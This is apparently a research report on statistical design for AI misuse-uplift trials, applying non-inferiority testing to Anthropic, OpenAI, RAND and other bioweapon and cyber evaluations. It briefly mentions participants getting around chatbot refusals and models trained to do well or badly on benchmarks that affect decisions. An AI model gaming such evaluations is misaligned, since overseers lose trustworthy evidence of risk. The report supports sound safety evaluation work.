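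One remedy is to preregister a curve instead of a single margin. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* calls this curve a non-inferiority frontier. It gives the largest acceptable success rate in the treated group for every possible base rate. For an uplift trial, the curve might allow an increase of 10 percentage points at a base rate of 20% but only 5 at a base rate of 5%. The researchers could then apply the margin for the base rate they observed, without choosing one after the fact.

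Planners of the next trial can use this trial's base rate of 6.6%. After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If they are right about 2030 and the base rate doesn't change, the true ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the base rate will be about 1.7, and a trial with a margin of 2 would need roughly 5,700 people per arm.

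## Worked example with graded answers: the Anthropic and OpenAI trials

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly run cheaper trials than Active Site's. In these trials, people write plans or answer questions, and specialists grade the results. Every participant contributes a score, so even a trial with ten people per arm can give a useful upper bound on uplift. But that bound depends on how much the scores varied, and developers don't always report the variation clearly.

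### Anthropic's trial of written plans

In Anthropic's May 2025 trial, each group had 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to write weapons plans. The models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, had their safeguards removed, and specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only arm |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
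| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Both ratios are below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, whose result it considered too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

A non-inferiority test needs an upper bound for the ratio of two averages. The simplest way to get one is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, as with success rates. If m is a group's average, s its standard deviation and n its size, then

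SE = √[(s₁/m₁)²/n₁ + (s₀/m₀)²/n₀],

where 1 marks the AI arm and 0 the internet-only arm. Suppose that the ± figures are standard deviations and that each group had ten people. For Sonnet 4, the standard error is √[(11/42)²/10 + (13/25)²/10] = 0.184, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is

(42/25) × e^(1.645 × 0.184) = 2.3.

For Opus 4 the bound is 3.4. With a margin of 2.8, Sonnet 4 passes and Opus 4 fails, which matches Anthropic's decisions.

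The log method is unreliable when the average in the denominator is uncertain, and the internet-only arm's average accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the Sonnet 4 calculation. Fieller's method avoids dividing by that average. If the true ratio is ρ, then the AI arm's average minus ρ times the internet-only average should be close to zero. For any ρ, the analyst calculates

t = (m₁ − ρ × m₀) / √(SE₁² + ρ² × SE₀²),

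where SE₁ and SE₀ are the standard errors of the two averages. The upper bound is the value of ρ at which t falls to −1.645, which is 2.4 for Sonnet 4 and 3.5 for Opus 4. Setting ρ to 2.8 tests the margin directly. Sonnet 4 gives t = (42 − 70)/12.0 = −2.33, a p-value of 0.01, and Opus 4 gives t = (63 − 70)/12.2 = −0.57, a p-value of 0.28. Groups this small call for a slightly larger critical value than 1.645, and some had only eight people, but neither correction changes either verdict.

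### What the ± stands for

All of this assumes that ± 13% is a standard deviation, but Anthropic doesn't define the figure in its description of the trial. It could also be a standard error or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The table gives the upper bounds for each reading, with ten people per group.

| Meaning of ± | Model | Ratio, log method | Ratio, Fieller's method | Difference |
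|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Sonnet 4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 26 points |
| Standard deviation | Opus 4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 48 points |
| Half of a 95% interval | Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 31 points |
| Half of a 95% interval | Opus 4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 53 points |
| Standard error | Sonnet 4 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 45 points |
| Standard error | Opus 4 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 68 points |

If the figures are standard errors, neither model passes. The two methods also give very different results. The internet-only average is estimated at 25 with a standard error of 13, so the true average could easily be close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any ratio. At the stricter 2.5% level that drug regulators use, Fieller's method would give no upper bound.

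This reading is unlikely, though. With ten people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 41. If scores run from 0 to 100, a group averaging 25 could have a standard deviation that large only if almost everyone scored close to 0 or 100, and a plan with critical errors probably didn't score close to 100.

It is harder to rule out that ± refers to a confidence interval. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of dangerous requests. That ± can't be a standard deviation, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result at that rate is about 12 points. Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts, so 0.30 is also too large for a standard error and closer to half the width of a 95% confidence interval. If ± means the same thing in the uplift trial, Sonnet 4 passes by the log method and fails by Fieller's.

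The safety claim for Sonnet 4 depends on a definition that Anthropic did not give, though it would have taken one sentence. If a developer publishes each arm's size, average and standard deviation, any reader can do the whole calculation.

The difference in average scores is more stable than the ratio because it doesn't require dividing by the uncertain internet-only average. In this trial, a ratio of 2.8 would have been a gain of 45 points, and Sonnet 4's upper bound is well below that under either plausible reading. But the 45-point margin was chosen after the fact, since it is calculated from the observed internet-only average.

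The Sonnet 4 trial may also have understated uplift, because Anthropic tested an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic called the results initial and planned more testing, which it did not expect to change its decision.

### Comparing an estimate with a threshold

Anthropic compared the observed ratios with 2.8 and did not report a test. If a model's true ratio is exactly 2.8, its observed ratio will fall below 2.8 about half the time, however many people take part. The non-inferiority test would pass that model 5% of the time. If the true ratio is 3.2 and the scores vary as in the first reading of the table, a trial with ten people per group has about a 22% chance of producing an observed ratio below 2.8 and about a 1% chance of passing the test.

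Opus 4 would have passed a plain comparison, since 2.53 is less than 2.8. Anthropic cautiously treated 2.53 as too close, but it had no stated rule for how close is too close. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 against a threshold of 2, which is much closer, and Anthropic said it would follow up on the results and ask more virologists for feedback.

An upper bound replaces this judgement with a calculation and shows when a larger trial would be worth running. If Sonnet 4's true ratio is 1.70 and the ± figures are standard deviations, a trial with 12 people per arm would have a 90% chance of passing at a margin of 2.8. If Opus 4's true ratio is 2.53, the same chance would require about 260 people per arm, so Anthropic was right to add safeguards rather than run a larger trial.

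### Anthropic's later trials with experts

For its later models, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic later reported that the Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people in the AI arm and 11 in the internet-only arm. With groups of that size, the upper bound on a ratio of 1.97 could be below 2 only if the standard deviation of the scores were about 2% of their average. If the scores varied as much as in the first reading of the May trial, the upper bound would be about 2.6.

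Small changes in scoring matter as much as chance when a result is this close to the threshold. Anthropic first reported an average score of 0.668 for people using Opus 4.5, and a score of about 0.678 would have reached the threshold of 2. Its next system card gave the same group's average as 0.61. That drop is almost six times the increase that would have reached the threshold.

Anthropic also counted critical failures, out of a possible 18. Any one of them would make the whole procedure fail, so fewer failures mean a more dangerous model.

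| Model | People in the AI arm | Average critical failures | Result that would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.8 | Below 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | Below 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | Below 1.8 |

Anthropic lowered the threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 in the system card for Opus 4.6, after consulting experts. It thought the new figure better represented the obstacles people meet when they turn a protocol into laboratory work. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have counted as a warning under the old threshold. Anthropic published the new threshold before the Mythos Preview results, so it can't have been fitted to them. However, someone who reads only the latest system card would not learn that the model had crossed the old threshold.

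The Mythos Preview trial does support the claim that the average is above 1.8. The null hypothesis is now that the true average is 1.8 or lower, and the analyst rejects it if the lower bound is above 1.8. With 12 people, the lower bound is above 1.8 unless the standard deviation is more than about 4.8 failures. Anthropic reports that the best protocol had two failures and that all but two participants had at least four. Since the average was 4.3, most participants must have had close to four or five, so the standard deviation must be well below 4.8.

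However, an attacker needs a protocol with no critical failures, and the average doesn't measure how often people write one. None of the 12 did, and the exact upper bound for zero successes out of 12 is 22%. That count alone doesn't rule out that one in five such experts would succeed.

In a second trial, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists between a group with Opus 4.6 and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. It preregistered that the warning sign would be a significant difference between the groups, with at least some participants fully succeeding. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. If the groups were equal in size and the scores varied as in the first reading of the May trial, the upper bound on the ratio of scores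 would be about 2.7.

Anthropic also pointed out that people using Opus 4.6 did not do significantly better than people using Opus 4.5. This is weak reassurance, because a comparison of two groups of ten has only about a 56% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. Anthropic was more careful in interpreting an even smaller trial, a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. Everyone did surprisingly well and there was no sign of uplift, but Anthropic concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way.

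More recent trials provide less evidence about how the model compares with the internet. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a chemistry trial with seven people using the model and three using only the internet, and reported "significant uplift" without giving scores. A trial with three controls can reveal a large uplift. If all seven people with the model outscored all three without it, a rank-based test would give a p-value of 1/120. But such a trial can't establish that uplift is small, because the upper bound would probably be at least two-thirds higher than the estimate. In the biology trial, all five teams of three appear to have used the model, and the uplift figures came from the teams' own ratings.

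Anthropic reports no internet-only arm for Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied on experts' ratings of the model and on an exercise in which five teams, three led by general biologists and two by specialists, worked on the same harmless problem with the model's help. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Here, finding no clear difference is worrying because it suggests that the model makes up for missing expertise, but five teams are too few to establish that. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says that most of Anthropic's conclusion depends on the model's weaknesses in these expert and non-expert exercises. A non-inferiority test can't be applied to this kind of evidence.

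### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The study is still useful because OpenAI explained its statistics and its doubts about them. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved GPT-4.

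| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of the gains was significant in OpenAI's one-sided t-tests, which used a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. It didn't name the group, but probably meant the experts, whose gain was larger.

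That footnote is enough to put limits on the upper bound. If the experts' gain of 0.88 was significant at the one-sided 5% level, it was at least 1.68 standard errors above zero, so the standard error was at most 0.52 and the upper bound at most 1.76 points. Correcting for about 50 comparisons (five measures, five questions and two groups) lowers the threshold to 0.001. The gain was not significant at that threshold, so it was less than about 3.27 standard errors above zero, which means the standard error was at least 0.27 and the upper bound at least 1.33. The experts' upper bound was therefore between about 1.3 and 1.8 points. If the students' scores were equally variable, their upper bound was between 0.7 and 1.1.

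OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" sets an upper bound, and the study supports it only if a gain of up to 1.8 points out of 10 counts as mild. Even the observed gain for experts was about 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium to large. The experts' result would fail with a margin of 1 point and pass with a margin of 2 points. OpenAI had set no margin, and said more research was needed on how large an effect would be meaningful.

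OpenAI did choose a threshold for individual answers, counting how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each question. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every question, though again the differences were not significant. Counts like these are even less informative with 25 people per arm. In an invented case where five people reach the threshold without the model and eight with it, the difference is 12 percentage points and the upper bound is about 31.

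The students' small gain is also hard to interpret. Experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. Some experts and some students given GPT-4 never used it. Even so, on two of the five questions, GPT-4 brought the students' accuracy up to the level of experts who had only the internet.

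OpenAI acknowledged that its statistical methods, like most, were designed to avoid false positives, while missing a real risk could be far worse when testing models. Its Bonferroni correction made a real risk easier to miss, because it raised the smallest uplift that the study had an 80% chance of detecting from about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations.

A non-inferiority test would not have needed a much larger study. With a margin of 1 point and the range of standard errors above, it would need 16 to 60 people per arm to give a harmless model a 90% chance of passing. OpenAI's trial had 25 per arm.

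## Reporting the result and deciding what it supports

Anthropic did not define its ± figures, and OpenAI called GPT-4's uplift "at most" mild without saying how large a mild uplift could be. Reports on medical trials have had similar gaps. *Ensayos aleatorizados de no inferioridad y de equivalencia* (Ciapponi, 2013) describes a review of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the researchers based the claim on a non-significant superiority test, and only 23% reported designing the study around a preset margin. A later review of drug trials found that almost all stated a margin, but only 24% explained how it was calculated.

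Medical researchers have a checklist for reporting non-inferiority and equivalence trials, which extends CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. Piaggio and colleagues updated the checklist in 2012. According to EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013), the update follows the 2010 edition of CONSORT. CONSORT changed again in 2025, but ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* lists the extension for use alongside the new edition.

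### What the report should contain

The table adapts these checklists to an uplift trial.

| Item | What the researchers should state |
|---|---|
| Design | That this is a non-inferiority trial, in the title and the abstract |
| Margin | The number, the reason for it and the date they fixed it |
| Sample size | That they calculated it from the margin, and the base rate and true uplift they assumed |
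| Result | Each arm's size and results, and the upper bound on uplift as both a difference and a ratio |
| Analyses | The result for everyone as assigned, and the result for people who used the model |
| Assay sensitivity | How the positive control did, and how many people in each arm used AI |
| Model | The exact version, its tools and settings, and whether it could refuse |
| Changes | Anything they altered after the trial began, and why |

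*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also requires the abstract to name the framework (superiority, non-inferiority, equivalence or exploratory) and the title to give the population, the AI tool and the comparison. If an abstract calls a study exploratory, readers know that a null result does not rule out meaningful uplift. These guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

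The CONSORT extension recommends stating conclusions on both non-inferiority and superiority. For an uplift trial, this means reporting whether uplift is below the margin and whether it is above zero, so that a developer can't leave out a real but small effect. The extension also recommends reporting whether the participants and outcomes resemble those in the trials that showed the standard treatment works. If the researchers derived their margin from a study of human tutors, they should say whether that study used similar novices and tasks.

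The AI guidelines make the analysis as assigned the main one and treat the effect among people who complied as a secondary check. A non-inferiority trial should put both results in the abstract, because the analysis as assigned can make a model look safe when participants rarely used it. The *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025) asks for the number and percentage of people in each group who received other relevant treatment. The equivalent here is the number of controls who used AI.

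Ferrara gives a good example of how to show assay sensitivity, although the study is not about misuse. Ferrara put an upper limit on how well language models could detect changes to their own computations, and also ran the same test on a model trained to detect them. That model classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones correctly, so the test could detect the ability. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to publish the score the AI gets working alone. That score is also useful here because, if the model alone beats the people using it, the participants probably got less out of it than a skilled attacker would.

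If a developer has to keep the tasks secret, an outside evaluator can check the protocol, data and analysis, and publish a statement of what it checked.

### Why the bound matters more than the verdict

The verdict "non-inferior" is useful only to people who accept the developer's margin. Ciapponi reproduces a more useful report from a trial of two kinds of lymph-node surgery. The ratio comparing overall survival was 0.79, with a 90% interval from 0.56 to 1.10, and the researchers had set the margin at 1.3. A surgeon who would accept a ratio of no more than 1.05 can see that the trial doesn't meet that stricter margin, because the interval extends to 1.10.

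Hopewell and colleagues ask reports to give both absolute and relative effects when the outcome is success or failure. Misuse researchers need both because some margins are differences and others are ratios. The Active Site trial's upper bounds were 5.4 percentage points for the difference and 2.2 for the ratio, so its result would meet a margin of 10 percentage points but not a margin of a doubling.

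Readers may also want a different level of certainty from the developer's. The invented trial with 50 people per arm has an upper bound of 9.6 points at the one-sided 5% level, so it passes the developer's test with a margin of 10 points. A reader who will accept only a 0.5% risk of false reassurance can use the standard error to calculate an upper bound of 13.5 points, which is too high to pass with the same margin.

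A government can compare a published bound on uplift with a classified margin without revealing the margin or the threat model behind it. The limit on the probability of false reassurance holds for any reader who would have used the same margin whatever the result.

### A three-way rule

Before the trial starts, the developer should write down what it will do after each possible result.

| Result | Condition | What the developer does |
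|---|---|---|
| Pass | The upper bound is below the margin in both analyses, and the trial meets its preregistered sensitivity checks | May claim no meaningful uplift for this model version |
| Fail | The lower bound is above the margin in either analysis | Restricts the model or relies on strong safeguards |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | Applies the same restrictions as for a fail, and decides whether a second trial is worthwhile |

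A fail doesn't require a positive control, because a trial that finds a large uplift has shown that it can detect one.

An inconclusive result has to lead to the same restrictions as a fail, or developers would have an incentive to run tiny trials. If a model's true uplift were 20 points, twice the margin, it would fail a trial with 15 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points only about 38% of the time. Nearly all the other results would be inconclusive, so a developer allowed to release after an inconclusive result would release this model about 62% of the time.

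The developer's next step depends on why the result was inconclusive. If the positive control did no better than the internet-only arm, more participants won't help, and the researchers need to fix the tasks, the training or the time allowed. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that people may read such a result as showing no risk, when the correct reading is that the design can't detect the risk.

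If the trial worked but was too small, a larger one may settle the question. But repeating trials until one passes raises the chance of passing a model with meaningful uplift. A model with uplift exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing one trial and about a 10% chance of passing at least one of two. The developer can keep the total risk at 5% by planning for at most two trials and testing each at 2.5%. If the first trial is inconclusive with an estimated uplift of 3 points, and that is the true uplift, the second would need about 172 people per arm for a 90% chance of passing. If the estimate is more than half the margin, the second trial would need over four times as many people as it would for a model with no uplift, and safeguards are probably a better investment.

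Developers need to build safeguards before the result arrives. In his post for METR, Righetti notes that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that starts building safeguards only after a failed or inconclusive result will be under pressure to reinterpret it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that regulators require a review whenever uplift exceeds a set ratio.

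### Wording the three results

The AI guidelines offer a template for stating a result. It covers the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimate and its interval, the comparison group and the study period, and it ends by saying where more evidence is needed. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the data. A non-inferiority trial also needs the margin and the bound. For the invented trials of written plans, the three results might read:

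- Pass: Over two days, access to model X (version 1.2, refusals removed) raised novices' average score by an estimated 3 points out of 100 compared with the internet alone. The upper bound was 9.6 points (a ratio of 1.3), or 9.8 points among people who used the model, so the trial rules out an uplift of 10 points, our preregistered margin, for this version and task.
- Fail: Access to model X raised novices' average score by an estimated 18 points. The lower bound was 11.4 points (a ratio of 1.3), so uplift exceeds our preregistered margin of 10 points.
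- Inconclusive: Access to model X raised novices' average score by an estimated 3 points, but the upper bound was 15.4 points (a ratio of 1.5). The trial cannot rule out an uplift above our preregistered margin of 10 points and does not support a claim of no meaningful uplift.

The phrase "no significant difference" would fit both the pass and the inconclusive result, so it should stay out of the abstract.

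### What a pass covers

A pass applies to the tasks, people and model version in the trial. SecureBio guesses in a post that the first people to misuse AI for a biological attack will more likely be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help than complete novices. If so, a pass among novices is weak evidence about the most likely attackers, and a developer worried about those attackers needs a separate trial.

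Passing the test also rules out meaningful uplift only on average, and an average can hide a large gain for a few people. Under the AI guidelines, researchers should name subgroups in advance, based for example on participants' skill and experience with AI, but testing whether the effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many people as testing the average effect. A trial of 50 people per arm is too small to rule out meaningful uplift in a subgroup. For example, if ten people in each arm already have laboratory experience and the two sets of ten score the same, the upper bound on uplift for experienced people is still 15.5 points. Researchers can at least report how many people in each arm reached a score they would consider dangerous. If nobody in an AI arm of 50 did, the true share could still be as high as 5.8%.

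The developer also has to define narrowly which model version the result covers. SecureBio's post notes that extra tools, further training and better prompts can substantially change what a model can do. Outsiders may take months to build such tools, so a pass can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A sensible report would say that the pass lapses after a fixed period, or as soon as the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. These conditions are little help for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone can retrain it.

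### Carrying a result over to a newer model

Developers usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, while a laboratory trial takes months. Righetti counted four new frontier models released during the Active Site trial. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks, which are quick to run on every model, still track what people can do with AI. He limits the proposal to cases where developers can at least partly reverse a release and a few months of higher risk would be tolerable. He suggests that if evidence were needed constantly, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as new models appear. That would preserve random assignment, but each model would be tested only on the people recruited while it was available.

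Under the twice-yearly schedule, most models would reach the public without their own trial. The 5% limit on false reassurance would apply only to the models in the trial, and claims about later models would depend on the benchmarks.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to make that step explicit with a regression, a formula fitted to past data that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ,

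where each BM is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on it. For biology, the benchmarks might combine graduate-level exams with tests of how reliably a model follows instructions. Developers would use the formula for minor new versions, and would run human trials as spot checks or when the forecast exceeded a threshold.

Suppose five models score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a single benchmark, and trials with 400 people per arm find uplifts of 1, 4, 3, 7 and 6 points. The best-fitting line rises by 0.13 points of uplift per benchmark point and forecasts an uplift of 8.1 points for a new model that scores 80. That is below a margin of 10 points, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the forecast is 12.9. So even after trials with 4,000 people in total, the forecast can't show that the new model's uplift is below the margin.

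There is much less real data. The nine public misuse evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list include only nine uplift ratios, covering four kinds of task. For plans to acquire a biological weapon, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a ratio of 2.1, while the next system card gives 1.5 for the same model. Differences between trials may be as large as the differences between models that the regression is supposed to detect.

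SecureBio's post suggests looking for more specific links, which it calls "correlates of uplift". Researchers would go through participants' conversations, find where a model misled them, and check whether newer models do better on a benchmark of the same step. Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that 2026 models avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes is a start. But the post also warns that usefulness can jump suddenly once a model reaches some level of ability, that companies may train models to do well or badly on benchmarks that affect decisions, and that benchmarks stop distinguishing models once most score near the top. The newest model is usually more capable than any tested in a trial, so the forecast has to extend beyond the data, where a sudden jump would make it most wrong.

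Random assignment does not protect against any of these errors, so a forecast is safer as a reason to withdraw a pass than to extend one. If a developer does extend a pass, the gap between the upper bound and the margin limits how far. In the invented regression, the trial that passed with a bound of 9.6 points could cover a successor that scores about three benchmark points higher. A trial with 400 people per arm and a bound of 5.3 could cover one that scores about 36 points higher. But five trials are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The same data allow a slope of 0.23 instead of 0.13, which would reduce the 36 points to about 20.

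## Why published uplift studies have rarely used these designs

No public trial of misuse uplift appears to have set an equivalence or non-inferiority test in advance. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first trials, a RAND exercise in which teams played attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one of the latest, which compares the new model Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3. The table lists the main trials that ended in some kind of null result.

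| Trial | Participants | Design | Preset margin | Wording of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, biology, 2024 | 15 teams | Test for a difference | None reported | "statistically indistinguishable" |
| OpenAI, biology, 2024 | 100 | Test for a difference | None | "at most a mild uplift" |
| Meta, chemical and biological plans, 2024 | Not published | Test for a difference | None reported | Not significant, no data |
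| Meta, cyber, 2024 | 62 | Test for a difference | None reported | Not significant, no data |
| Anthropic, biology (Claude Sonnet 4), 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Observed ratio against a threshold | 2.8 times the control score | Below the threshold |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025 | 10 | Pilot | None | "not sufficiently powered" |
| Hong and colleagues, biology laboratory, 2026 | 153 | Declared superiority trial | None | "no significant difference" |
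| Aguirre and colleagues, cyber, 2026 | 157 | Test for a difference | None in the summary | "Limited evidence of uplift" |
| Gupta and colleagues, four weapon types, 2026 | 527 | Test for a difference, plus a minimum size | 10% of each scale | "no material uplift" (biological and nuclear) |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, biology, 2026 | 20 | Comparison of two models | None reported | "neither model offers material bio uplift" |

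The Meta entries come from a list of nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled. Seven of the nine include at least one non-significant result. The list has columns for design, sample size and results but none for a margin, and few if any of the evaluations set one.

Google is not on the list. In the example Vaccaro and colleagues describe, Google asked specialists to judge a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions, which measures the model's knowledge rather than how much it adds to what a person can do.

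Some companies may have run equivalence or non-inferiority tests privately. Of the 16 studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

### The RAND study of 2024

RAND recruited 15 teams of three people. Twelve teams worked on four attack scenarios, three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had a chatbot as well. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in scores, and Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 0.94, so the teams with chatbots scored slightly lower on average.

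RAND's descriptions of this result differ in strength. The report describes the scores of plans written with a chatbot as "statistically indistinguishable" from those of the other plans. The abstract says that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a third version, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. A forum post summarising the study was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*.

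Walsh thought RAND's conclusion might be overstated, because the study tested only whether teams could write a plan. He added that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants. This second criticism applies to any null result, even when the model adds nothing, and RAND could have answered it by reporting an upper bound on the uplift. With four teams on the internet alone and eight with a chatbot, that bound would have been about 1.1 standard deviations even if the two groups had scored the same, which psychologists would call a very large effect.

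The study also had trouble with assay sensitivity. No plan was viable, so there was little room for differences to show. Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' refusals, and RAND added a team with long experience of language models partway through the study. That team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND took this as a sign that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. One team of three is weak evidence for that, but if it is true, scores varied so much between teams that 12 teams could not have ruled out much.

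RAND acknowledged some of this, saying that future tests should be more sensitive, with more models, more researchers and less irrelevant variation (*RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*).

### Missing margins and small samples

The most obvious explanation for the lack of non-inferiority tests is that researchers have not agreed on a margin. The problem also arises in medicine. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) cites statisticians who ranked defining and justifying the margin among the "most difficult issues" in non-inferiority trials. OpenAI's researchers knew in 2024 that they had no margin.

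But two of the developers in the table did fix a number beforehand and still did not run a non-inferiority test. Anthropic compared its observed ratios with the threshold, without using an upper confidence bound. Gupta and colleagues used their 10% threshold only as an extra condition for calling uplift material, though it could have served as a non-inferiority margin. In the biological part of their study, 49 people used the model from the start and 90 planned without it. If we assume for illustration that scores had a standard deviation of 20% of the scale, a model that gave no uplift would have had about an 88% chance of passing the test on any one measure. The chance of passing on every measure would have been lower, but the study was large enough for the test to be worth running.

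So the lack of an agreed margin can't be the whole explanation, and neither can sample size. Ruling out a doubling of rare successes in a laboratory would take about a thousand people, which explains why nobody has done it. But trials with graded scores can need far fewer people, and OpenAI's 25 per arm was within the range needed for a margin of one point.

Researchers with a small sample can also publish an upper bound without collecting more data. A small sample can't support a reassuring claim, but Beam's developers made one from a study of 20 participants. Each participant had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3, and one participant's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's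 points.

The developers acknowledged that the estimates were uncertain, but then wrote that because of the small sample and the outlier "we can only conclude" that neither model offers material uplift. A small sample can't support that conclusion, because if one person in ten scores above zero, the true share could be as high as 39%. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it could not measure what either model adds to a search engine. At most, it could have shown that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. That would be useful to know before a release, but it would not show how much Kimi K3 helps.

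### Cost and speed

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of a team of four for over a year, while they designed and piloted the tasks, got ethical approval and recruited the participants. In a post for METR, Righetti argues that cost is a smaller barrier than people assume. He estimates that one biology benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, cost $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. Companies could pool contributions, or government institutes could run the trials. He thinks the scarce resource is people who can run such a study well. This fits Paskov and colleagues' interviews, in which ten of the 16 experts had worked on only one uplift study of a language model.

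Cost and scarce staff explain why there are few trials. They explain the choice of null hypothesis less well, because a team that has paid for a trial can test either null. Cost affects this choice mainly when the non-inferiority test needs a larger sample than the superiority test.

The pace of model releases is a better explanation. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. A claim of no meaningful uplift applies only to the model tested, so it can be out of date before it is published, whereas evidence that a model does help is likely to stay relevant to its successors.

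RAND's cyber trial shows how fast this can happen. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave participants three chains of hacking tasks, each leading to a complete attack. Almost nobody could finish the harder ones, with or without AI. RAND published the results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that models running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer by itself, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The models needed only simple prompts and a little supervision, and the total cost was less than $20.

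If the original trial had passed a non-inferiority test, the result would have been correct for the chatbots of August 2025 but useless, by the time the trial was published, as a guide to what a novice could then do. A researcher who expects this may reasonably decide not to pay for a larger sample.

### Studies built as early warnings

OpenAI called its study a step toward "an early warning system" and said its finding was not conclusive but was a starting point for further research. A warning system is meant to detect danger, and a superiority test suits that purpose if the trial is large enough. Active Site likewise described its trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 models. On its summary page, it said that the models gave no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure, but also that the results suggested a positive trend.

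This is a fair account of what the researchers intended, but readers then treat the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. A forum post about OpenAI's study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although the post quotes OpenAI's own summary, which includes the phrase "mild uplifts". An early-warning study therefore needs an upper bound on uplift, even if its designers never meant to prove safety.

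Habit probably plays a part too. When Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems their experts raised, they left out the standard category of statistical conclusion validity, because the experts had talked about defining, identifying and generalising effects and not about estimating them. Half of the 16 study teams included a social scientist. The experts worried about refusals that appeared halfway through a study, control participants who cheated and tasks that did not resemble the real world. These are serious problems, but researchers preoccupied with them are unlikely to ask whether their null hypothesis should be meaningful uplift instead of no uplift.

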